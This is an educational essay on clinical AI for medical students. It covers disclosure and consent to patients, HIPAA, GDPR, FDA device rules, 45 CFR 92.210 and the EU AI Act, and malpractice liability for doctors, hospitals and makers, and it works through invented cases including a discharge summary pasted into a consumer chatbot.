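Other states have their own rules. The American Medical Association lists a Utah law on AI in clinical care, and laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah on AI in mental health. In *States are writing their own playbook*, Horowitz (2026) reports that states are also setting different rules for note-writing tools and chatbots. American students often move to another state for residency, so they should learn to look up the local rule instead of memorising one.

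Two California laws on AI in health care take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent judgment when they use AI advice. SB 503 requires developers to tell hospitals and clinics how they evaluated a tool for performance and bias and, if they have the information, how well its training data represent different groups. SB 503 should give doctors more to tell patients, though neither law is mainly about disclosure to patients.

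### One consultation with three tools

In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman had a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. Image-triage software moved the X-ray to the front of the radiologist's queue, and further tests found early lung cancer. She has come to discuss treatment with a doctor and a medical student. Another program has analysed her record and recommends surgery over radiotherapy. The clinic also has a system that records visits and drafts the notes.

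| Tool | Tell her? | Explain its part? | Ask permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording system | Yes, before it starts | What happens to the recording and who checks the note | Yes |
| Image triage | Yes, though a general notice may be enough | Briefly, or more fully if she asks or it caused a delay | No |
| Treatment recommendation | Yes | Yes, including its limits and the doctor's own view | For the treatment, but not separately for software that has already run |

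The recording comes first because the student has to ask the patient before switching it on. It captures a private conversation, perhaps including things about her family, and she can easily refuse because the doctor can write the note by hand. California generally makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone agrees, whereas in Texas one participant's agreement is usually enough. The ethical reasons for asking are the same in both states. If the patient's daughter is in the room, the student should ask her too.

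The student should tell the patient that the software will record the visit to draft a note, that the doctor will check the note, and that she can refuse or pause the recording without affecting her care. The patient may also want to know who keeps the audio and for how long. If nobody at the clinic can answer, it shouldn't be recording patients. A patient who agrees to a recording for the note hasn't agreed to let the company train its next model on her voice. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, by British colorectal surgeons, recommends separate consent for treatment, data use and the development of AI tools.

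The triage software needs much less discussion. It affected when the radiologist saw the X-ray, and the patient can't now choose a different order. Under Cohen's analysis, the doctor probably has no duty to mention it. The framework by Mello and colleagues also gives little reason for an individual conversation, although a scan ranked too low could delay a diagnosis. People interviewed for the Northern Ireland study *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* had mixed feelings about explicit consent, and some thought patients might not need to know about the software once initial testing was over. The National Health Service there treats consent to such tools as implied.

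Still, four in five Americans in the Pew survey wanted to know if AI was used to analyse their scans. One sentence is enough to tell them: "Software flagged your X-ray as urgent, and a radiologist then read it." In Texas, the doctor should disclose the software's use in any case, because flagging a suspected cancer is arguably a diagnostic use. If the software had put the patient's X-ray at the back of the queue and she had waited three weeks, she would deserve a full explanation, as she would for any other delay.

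The treatment recommendation needs the most explanation because an error could lead to the wrong treatment and the patient has a real choice. The doctor should describe surgery and radiotherapy, with the risks of each, and ask what matters most to her. The doctor can then say that the software recommended surgery and explain why they agree or disagree. If the developers tested it on few people with lungs as weak as hers, the doctor should tell her that too. The student can check that she understands by asking her to describe the options in her own words.

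The patient is consenting to the operation. Asking her permission to use the software at this stage would be meaningless, because it has already analysed her record. To offer a real choice, a clinic would have to ask before running the software and have another way of reaching a recommendation. She can still reject the advice or seek a second opinion.

A teacher can change the facts of the case to see whether students change what they would tell the patient. If the insurer will pay only for the treatment the software recommends, the doctor should tell her, because that restricts the advice she is getting. If the doctor disagrees with the software and recommends radiotherapy, the disagreement is also worth mentioning, since a careful patient might want another opinion before deciding. She might also ask what the doctor would have recommended without the software. That is hard to answer honestly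 unless the doctor formed a view before looking at the output.

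## Which laws on privacy, discrimination and AI products should students know?

Medical students must not put patient information into a chatbot unless the hospital has a suitable contract with the company behind it. This legal rule is among the simplest, and it is the one students are most likely to break with AI. Most other legal duties fall on hospitals and manufacturers, and several changed in 2026. Students still need to know these laws in outline, because they affect which tools regulators have checked and who must look for bias.

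### Subjects without rules

*What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?* includes 17 objectives on law, but none names a statute or regulator. Students are to describe "regulatory approval processes", define cybersecurity and identify copyright issues. This general wording suits a list drawn from many countries, but teachers have to find the specifics themselves. The most concrete objective covers the risks of entering health information into public chatbots, but not the law that applies. None mentions discrimination law, so students could learn that a biased tool is unjust but not that using it may be illegal.

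Katznelson and Gerke are more specific. They teach privacy through a real lawsuit and discuss which products the FDA reviews. The table lists the main rules a new doctor would encounter in the US and the European Union (EU).

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US) | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | In force |
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and their contractors | In force, with amendments proposed |
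| Medical device law (US) | Manufacturers | In force, with new FDA guidance on decision support |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Manufacturers | In force |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (US) | Providers and insurers that receive federal money | In force, but its reach on race is less certain since July |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers, and organisations that use AI | Partly in force, with the rules for AI in medical devices delayed to August 2028 |

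### May a student put patient data into a chatbot?

The main US law on health privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. Its Privacy Rule protects health information that could identify a patient. Hospital staff don't need the patient's written authorisation to use this information for treatment, payment or running the hospital, which includes training students. Before an outside company handles the information for the hospital, the two must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company can do with the data and requires the company to keep the data secure.

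Whether a student can lawfully enter patient information into a language model therefore depends more on the contract than on the software. The same model can be lawful to use through the hospital's account and unlawful through the student's own. Paying for a personal subscription doesn't change this, and neither does switching off the setting that lets the company train on conversations, because the patient's information has still gone to a company that had no right to receive it. Patients can paste their own records wherever they like, since HIPAA doesn't restrict them.

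The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the Privacy Rule and a separate rule on data security. Its recent cases mostly involve bigger failures than one student's mistake. In June and July 2026, for example, HHS announced settlements with a health plan and a health care system after ransomware attacks.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leads to much the same answer. Health data are a special category, which organisations may use only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or care provided by staff bound to secrecy. The hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A company that handles data on the hospital's behalf is a "processor" and needs a contract with it. The hospital must also share no more data than the task requires and meet extra conditions before sending data outside the European Economic Area.

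The AI Act's amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, keeps EU data protection law in force alongside the Act. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Why deleting the name isn't enough

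In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data that contained no names by matching his postcode, date of birth and sex with a public list of voters. She later estimated that the combination of these three facts was unique for 87% of Americans, although Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% using newer census data.

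A few facts can be enough to identify someone because few people share all of them. Suppose a town has 10,000 male residents whose dates of birth are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 29,200 possible dates, so each man shares his with an average of 0.34 others, and about 71% of the men share theirs with none of the others. If a record gives only the year of birth, about 125 men match it. If it also lists a disease that affects one person in 10,000, probably only one of them does.

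Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify data in two ways, after which the Privacy Rule no longer applies to the data. The first is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The second is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, all dates more precise than a year and ages over 89. With the second method, the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

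A discharge summary is hard to clean in this way because its narrative can include clues to the patient's identity, such as that the patient is a judge or was hurt in a crash that made the local news. A student who deletes only the name at the top has removed one of the 18 identifiers and may have left all of these clues in the text.

Under the GDPR, replacing a name with a code doesn't make data anonymous for the hospital that holds the key. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may not count as personal for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. This ruling is unlikely to protect a student who shares coded records, because a detailed medical history can identify someone without the key.

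### Which AI counts as a medical device?

In the US, a product is generally a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker's intended use is what matters, so a general chatbot doesn't become a device just because a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. Since 2016, the law has also excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA explains the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet all four of these criteria to escape device regulation:

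1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans is therefore a device, however well it shows the basis for its results. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exclusion either, although under separate policies the FDA doesn't enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products.

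The biggest change in 2026 concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't said how a developer should judge what is "clinically appropriate". Developers will presumably make that judgment first themselves.

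Going by its own examples, the FDA would not oversee a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would oversee one that predicts such problems in the next 24 hours. It also would not oversee a program that drafts a summary and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but a program that analyses the image itself is a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

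Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) reports that the FDA also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion. But under the guidance, software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A sepsis alert would therefore probably still count as a device.

In the lung cancer consultation described earlier, the software that triaged the X-ray is a medical device. The program that recommended surgery from the patient's record might not be, if it shows the doctor the basis for its recommendation. Students shouldn't assume that the FDA has reviewed a tool just because it appears in the hospital's record system.

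The fourth criterion is useful even to doctors with no interest in device law. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed, including any groups of patients for whom its accuracy is untested. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warns developers that the more opaque their software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device. A developer whose software falls outside the device rules should already have this description ready for a doctor who asks.

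This approach has a weakness because it relies on the doctor to catch errors. The FDA acknowledges automation bias in the guidance, but a busy doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, or may not notice what is wrong. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment often missed even obvious faults.

### What clearance does and doesn't show

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The product must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety question. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence.

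FDA clearance is valuable because it means someone outside the company has examined the company's evidence for a stated use. For an image classifier, that evidence is often accuracy on stored scans, which can't show whether patients do better when doctors use the classifier. Clearance also doesn't show that the tool will work on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. If the FDA has cleared software to find bleeding on adults' brain scans, a doctor who uses it on a child may be relying on software that has never been tested on children.

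The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by the manufacturer's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the four American criteria. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before the manufacturer can attach the CE mark and sell it. A program that American law excludes because doctors can review the basis for its recommendations may therefore need outside assessment in Europe. Like FDA clearance, the CE mark shows that a product met the legal requirements for its stated purpose, but it does not show that the product improves care in every hospital.

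### Who must look for discrimination?

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health care. A regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) defines these as any tools, automated or not, used to support clinical decisions, which includes both paper scoring charts and neural networks.

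The regulation has three parts:

- An organisation must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as an input.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The second and third duties have applied since 1 May 2025. All three bind HHS, the health insurance exchanges and organisations that receive federal funds. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives hospitals, other providers and insurers as examples. A doctor who owns a practice may be responsible for complying, while an employed doctor or a student normally works under the hospital's policies. A software company isn't covered just because it sells to hospitals.

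A hospital's duty to identify tools depends on the tools' inputs, which is an odd way to find bias. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased against Black patients even though it didn't use race. Because it used age and sex, a hospital would still have had to identify it and then reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital would have no specific duty to identify a model that used only postcode and past spending, for example, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

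This regulation has become harder to interpret. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The government's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The second change may matter more. In July 2026, HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means a policy harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it to, as with the cost program. HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination.

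LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) describes the change as limited to Title VI, so 92.210 remains in force. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and HHS's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a hospital unintentionally uses a racially biased model. The hospital must still make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination, but it is now doubtful whether it violates the general ban if the bias remains.

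The change also affects whether a model may use race as an input. According to LeadingAge, HHS removed a provision that had let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. Neither the removal nor 92.210 forbids every use of race in a clinical formula. But a hospital that uses race to direct more care to an underserved group now has weaker legal protection, and should get legal advice first.

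A hospital in the EU that wants to test a tool for racial bias faces a privacy problem, because the GDPR treats data on ethnic origin as a special category. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use AI, when using the data is strictly necessary.

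### What does the EU AI Act ask of people who use AI?

Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, a "deployer" is an organisation or person that uses AI in their work. The hospital is normally the deployer when a doctor it employs uses its software, but a doctor who buys a tool for their own practice is the deployer.

Since February 2025, deployers have had a duty to promote AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. They originally had to take measures to "ensure" a sufficient level among staff, but the July 2026 amendment requires only measures that support its development. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers must still act but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a set level. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) is less clear because it describes the duty as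 shifting to the Commission and member states, which could mislead a hospital into thinking it no longer has one.

The duty covers staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf, which could well include a student on placement. It doesn't require medical schools to put AI on the curriculum.

The stricter duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes most AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias, which the Act names. A hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight requirement is the most relevant to medical education. Even a well-trained junior doctor can't provide this oversight if they aren't allowed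 to depart from the software's advice.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. White & Case and Cooley give the new dates:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage of patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. The Commission can limit particular requirements where device law already provides equal protection.

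Cooley explains that a developer that lawfully sold a model of a product before the 2028 deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until the developer significantly changes the design. A hospital could use such a system for years, so a doctor in 2029 will need to ask when the product came onto the market. Device law and the GDPR continue to apply, including the GDPR's limits on important decisions made entirely by a computer.

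### A discharge summary in a consumer chatbot

In an invented case, a student has to present a patient at a teaching session the next morning. The patient is a ferry captain from a small island town who spent nine days in hospital with a rare adrenal tumour. The student deletes the patient's name and record number from the discharge summary, pastes the rest into a free chatbot on their phone, and asks for a one-page version. The pasted text still includes the patient's town, job and dates of stay.

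This isn't de-identified under HIPAA, because the town and the dates remain. Anyone who knows the island could probably name the patient. Hospitals may use patient information for teaching, so the presentation was a legitimate use of his record, but sending it to the chatbot company was a breach.

| Who | Under US law | Under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Breaks the hospital's rules and the duty of confidentiality; criminal charges are possible for knowing violations, but unlikely here | Uses data outside the hospital's instructions, and might be treated as a controller for having used them for personal purposes |
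| Hospital | Answers for the disclosure under HIPAA; has also failed in its own duties if it didn't train the student or take reasonable precautions | Answers for the security of the data as controller; must also have taken steps to support AI literacy |
| Chatbot company | Usually not bound by HIPAA, because it never agreed to work for the hospital; other privacy laws may apply | Has its own GDPR duties for personal data it holds |

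Under HIPAA, students on placement are part of the hospital's workforce, whether or not they are paid, so the hospital is responsible for what they do. The medical school may share responsibility if it promised to provide the privacy training. A supervisor who suggested using the chatbot would also be at fault.

In the US, the hospital must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach unless it can show a low probability that his information was compromised. That probability depends on how sensitive the details were, who received them, whether anyone saw them and what the hospital can do to limit the damage. In the EU, the hospital has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put the patient at risk. It must also tell the patient if the risk is high. The student should therefore report the mistake at once. Deleting the conversation may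 help, but it doesn't undo the disclosure.

The other laws hardly matter here, because the student broke no device law and writing a shorter summary for a class isn't a clinical decision. If the student had asked the chatbot whether to change the captain's medicines and the team had followed its answer, the hospital would arguably have been using a decision support tool under 92.210.

The student could lawfully have used a chatbot for this task if the hospital had an approved one under a suitable contract, and if the student had followed the hospital's rules and entered no more detail than necessary. This is a good reason for hospitals to provide one. Ahmed and Khayal report a concern in the literature that very restrictive policies lead students to hide their use of AI rather than stop. A student who fears punishment for any use may also be slower to report a breach.

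### Teach the rules, or teach how to find them?

The case against teaching specific rules is that they go out of date. In 2026 alone, the FDA revised its guidance twice in January, the EU postponed its high-risk rules days before they were due to start, and HHS changed how it treats unintended racial discrimination. A student who began a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030, after the new EU deadlines.

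But some rules change more slowly. Hospitals have had to follow the HIPAA Privacy Rule since 2003 and the GDPR since 2018, and doctors' duty of confidentiality is far older than either. The chatbot case would probably have the same answer in 2030. Students can also break privacy law in a moment on their phones, and knowing how to search a legal database won't prevent this if they don't realize they should check.

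It therefore makes sense to divide the material by who has to act, and when. Students should know the rules that govern their own everyday conduct, such as what they can paste into a chatbot, why deleting a name isn't enough and whom to tell after a mistake. For laws that govern manufacturers and hospitals, they need to understand the purpose of each law and be able to check its current state. Any doctor may need to find out whether a tool is a cleared device and for what use, but few will need to recite the four FDA criteria.

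Teachers can test how well students look up the law. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy Deployer Obligations 2026* looks current from its title but quotes the literacy duty as it stood before July. A teacher could give students this page and ask whether a hospital must still "ensure" that its staff are AI-literate. To answer, students would have to find the official text, check its date and look for amendments. They should also learn when to stop searching and ask the hospital's privacy officer, especially on points that the official pages leave unclear, such as 92.210 and race.

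## Who is accountable when clinical AI harms a patient?

Doctors are accountable for how they use an AI tool's output, but hospitals and software makers can also be at fault. A hospital may install a tool without testing it, or a maker may leave a known weakness out of the instructions. In the US, patients will often find it easier to win compensation from the doctor or the hospital than from the maker. Courses tend to stress the doctor's responsibility, so students may not learn that hospitals and makers can also owe a patient an explanation or money.

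### Blame, professional accountability and compensation

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Philosophers usually blame someone only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, about the risk. Professional accountability is a doctor's duty to explain and justify decisions to patients, employers and the licensing board, which can order retraining or revoke their licence. Legal liability is mainly about who pays. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the care fell below the legal standard, and that this caused an injury.

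A person or institution can have one kind of responsibility without the others. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted prescription without reading it deserves blame even if a pharmacist catches the error and the patient has no injury to claim for. A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A doctor who reasonably relied on a well-tested tool may deserve no blame, but still owes the patient an account of what went wrong.

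Teaching materials often use the same word for all three. One objective of the 2026 session that Cunningham and colleagues ran in San Antonio was for students to recognise that "clinicians are responsible for all patient care decisions". The students worked through a breast screening case with a language model of their choice. Their teachers welcomed the differences between the models' answers, because comparing them reinforced that the final decision belongs to the doctor. This is a good lesson, because a student who has seen a classmate get different advice can hardly claim later that the AI made the decision.

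The objective is about right as a statement of professional accountability. It is incomplete as a statement of law, because hospitals and the tool's makers can be liable too. It also sometimes blames doctors wrongly, because a doctor may have had no way of knowing that the tool was wrong. Finally, it covers only decisions, and software can harm a patient before any clinician has made one. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the example of a triage system that misjudges how serious a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge.

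Practising doctors disagree about who would be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In the interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor thought that a psychiatrist who leaves a suicidal patient's care to a machine is still at fault if the patient dies. Others worried about the opposite case, where they talk to the patient and then disagree with the software.

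### Why standard care is the safest choice for the doctor

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out when a doctor who uses AI is likely to be liable. They started from the usual rule in malpractice law, which compares a doctor's care with what a competent doctor in the same specialty would provide. They then considered whether the AI's advice matched standard care, whether it was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

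| AI's advice | Right for the patient? | Doctor's response | Injury? | Liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows it | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects it | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows it | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects it | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows it | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects it | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows it | Yes | Yes |
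| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects it | No | No |

Price, Gerke and Cohen consider eight situations and find the doctor liable in only two, both of which involve nonstandard care that injured the patient. A doctor who gives standard care is not liable in their analysis, whatever the AI recommends. They conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes AI's potential to improve care.

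To see how large the waste could be, suppose a tool recommends nonstandard treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, while standard care is right for the other 20. A doctor who always follows the tool injures 20 patients and could be liable to all of them, but one who always rejects it injures 80 and is liable to none. In practice, few doctors would know the tool was right so often, and without good evidence that it is accurate, they should be wary of unusual advice.

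The scheme is a simplification, because medicine often has several accepted treatments for a condition. The standard can also change, since going without a tool could count as poor care once enough competent doctors rely on it. The AMA's brief on state policy lists liability for not using AI alongside liability for using it. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that lets courts find common practice inadequate. Where courts adopt it, following common practice will give less protection to a doctor who ignores a well-proven tool.

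AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises further practical advice from Price and his co-authors. They advise doctors to learn when to use a particular tool and how far to trust it. They also recommend that doctors press their professional societies to evaluate tools, press their hospitals to vet products before buying them, and check with their malpractice insurer. Students can practise the first step at medical school and complete the last with a phone call before starting a new job.

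### What courts have decided so far

Courts have heard few cases about AI in medicine, so Mello and Guha looked at software more broadly. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they analysed 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, inside and outside health care. The health care claims were of three main types:

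- Defective software for managing care or resources harmed a patient, who typically sued the maker.
- A doctor consulted software about a patient's care, and the patient sued the doctor for wrongly following or ignoring it.
- Software inside a device, such as a surgical robot, malfunctioned, and the patient sued the device maker, the hospital or both.

Claims against makers are difficult to win. American courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, so patients may have to prove carelessness, which product liability law doesn't always require. A patient who alleges a faulty design usually also has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is hard to do for a model with millions of adjustable numbers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that it is also hard to prove what caused the injury if nobody can tell why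 a black-box model failed.

Contracts can also protect developers. *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court, concerned a screening program for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This gives companies a good reason to say in every licence that the doctor decides, even when the doctor has little ability to check the program's output.

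Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who thinks courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. His view may be consistent with the Alabama decision, since he is describing AI cases in general and that decision is from 2023. But it would be misleading to teach students that either answer is settled law.

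Mello and Guha's main addition to the 2019 scheme is that liability risk varies from tool to tool. They suggest that hospitals consider how likely the tool is to make errors and of what kind, how likely staff are to catch them, how much harm an uncaught error would do, and how likely the injured patient would be to win compensation. A note-writing tool whose drafts a doctor reads the same day carries low risk on most of these measures, while a tool used to decide which emergency department patients can go home carries much higher risk. They also advise hospitals to negotiate the contract, because buyers can sometimes refuse a clause that shifts the maker's liability to them.

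### How would a jury see it?

In the US, lay jurors decide the malpractice cases that go to trial, and they may not reason the way lawyers expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

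When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it, which fits the scheme by Price, Gerke and Cohen. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, however, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were no better protected than those who accepted it. Jurors seem to care both whether the treatment was normal and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice, and a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice meets only the first of these criteria. Tobia and colleagues therefore think malpractice law is less of an obstacle to medical AI than many legal scholars feared.

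In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave participants a story in which a patient sues a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for 682. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether they told participants its error rate. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

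| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and it rarely misses one | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but many of its alerts are false | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists were blamed much more when the AI disagreed with them, but not significantly less when it agreed. Radiologists who know this might call patients back whenever the software raises an alert, even if they are confident that the scan is normal. That could be safer for the radiologist but worse for the patients called back, most of whom would be healthy if the tool's positive predictive value were low. Information about the AI's error rates reduced blame, clearly so in the brain bleed case, which gives hospitals another reason to record how often their tools are wrong.

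Both experiments asked individuals about a short written story, whereas real jurors hear from experts and a judge and have to agree with one another. Most malpractice claims also end before trial. The percentages are therefore best used to compare versions of a story, not to estimate a radiologist's chance of losing a case.

In some countries, court-appointed experts effectively decide whether a doctor was negligent. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues ran a randomised trial across countries to test whether the American pattern extends to these legal systems (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). This matters for teaching outside the US, because a medical expert is likely to have firmer views than a juror about what standard care is.

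### Is it fair to hold the doctor solely responsible?

Moral responsibility requires knowledge and control, and a doctor who uses a black-box model may have little of either. The hospital often chose the tool and switched it on for everyone. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, but protects the technology and the company that made it.

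Holding the doctor solely responsible may not make patients safer either. It protects patients only if doctors can catch the tool's errors, and automation bias makes even experienced doctors unreliable at this. It also gives the maker less reason to fix the tool. If a company loses nothing when its software misses a cancer, its only reasons to keep testing are conscience and reputation.

The best reply to these arguments is that the doctor is easier for an injured patient to hold accountable. When many people each contribute a little to a disaster, each can truthfully say that others contributed too. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. The patient may then have to investigate a hospital's purchasing committee, a software company and whoever supplied the training data. But the patient has already met the doctor, who had a duty to them and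 usually has insurance.

Sharing liability can also cost patients money. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and finds the doctor 50% at fault, the hospital 20% and the AI's maker 30%. In a state where each pays only its own share, the patient loses $600,000 if the maker has gone bankrupt. In a state with joint liability, the patient can collect everything from the hospital, which then has to recover the maker's share.

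The reply shows that patients need somebody to turn to, but that person doesn't have to pay for everything. A hospital could name one doctor to explain the error to the patient and still bear the cost itself. It could then use its contracts to recover money from the AI's maker, which would be far harder for a patient to do. New Zealand goes further and compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault.

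### Where doctors, hospitals, makers and regulators stand

The AMA set out its position in several documents in 2026, including *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability*, which calls for "clear accountability" to protect patients and support innovation. The framework, which Muoio (2026) dates to 29 October in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the tool's development and use is outside their control.

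*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also criticizes indemnification clauses. In such a clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. A hospital that has agreed to indemnify a software company may have to pay for injuries that the company caused.

In November the AMA went further and called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim reports three main demands:

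- Doctors who use an AI product as intended should have protection from liability if it injures a patient.
- AI companies should have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

The third demand is the easiest to defend, because it places liability on whoever made the choice. The first could leave some patients without compensation. If a tool finds 90% of cancers, as its maker promised, a patient whose cancer it misses can't easily show that the tool was defective. If the doctor used the tool as intended but overlooked an obvious lump, a broad liability shield could also block a claim against the doctor. A well-written law would have to define intended use to include reasonable medical judgement.

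The AMA also adopted a policy in November that separates AI, as a tool that supports care, from the practice of medicine. It announced the policy in *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, from its press office, and *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, on its digital health pages. The AMA can consistently insist that only doctors practise medicine and ask for protection when their tools have hidden faults, just as a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug isn't normally liable if the factory contaminated it. The comparison doesn't extend to errors that a careful doctor would have noticed.

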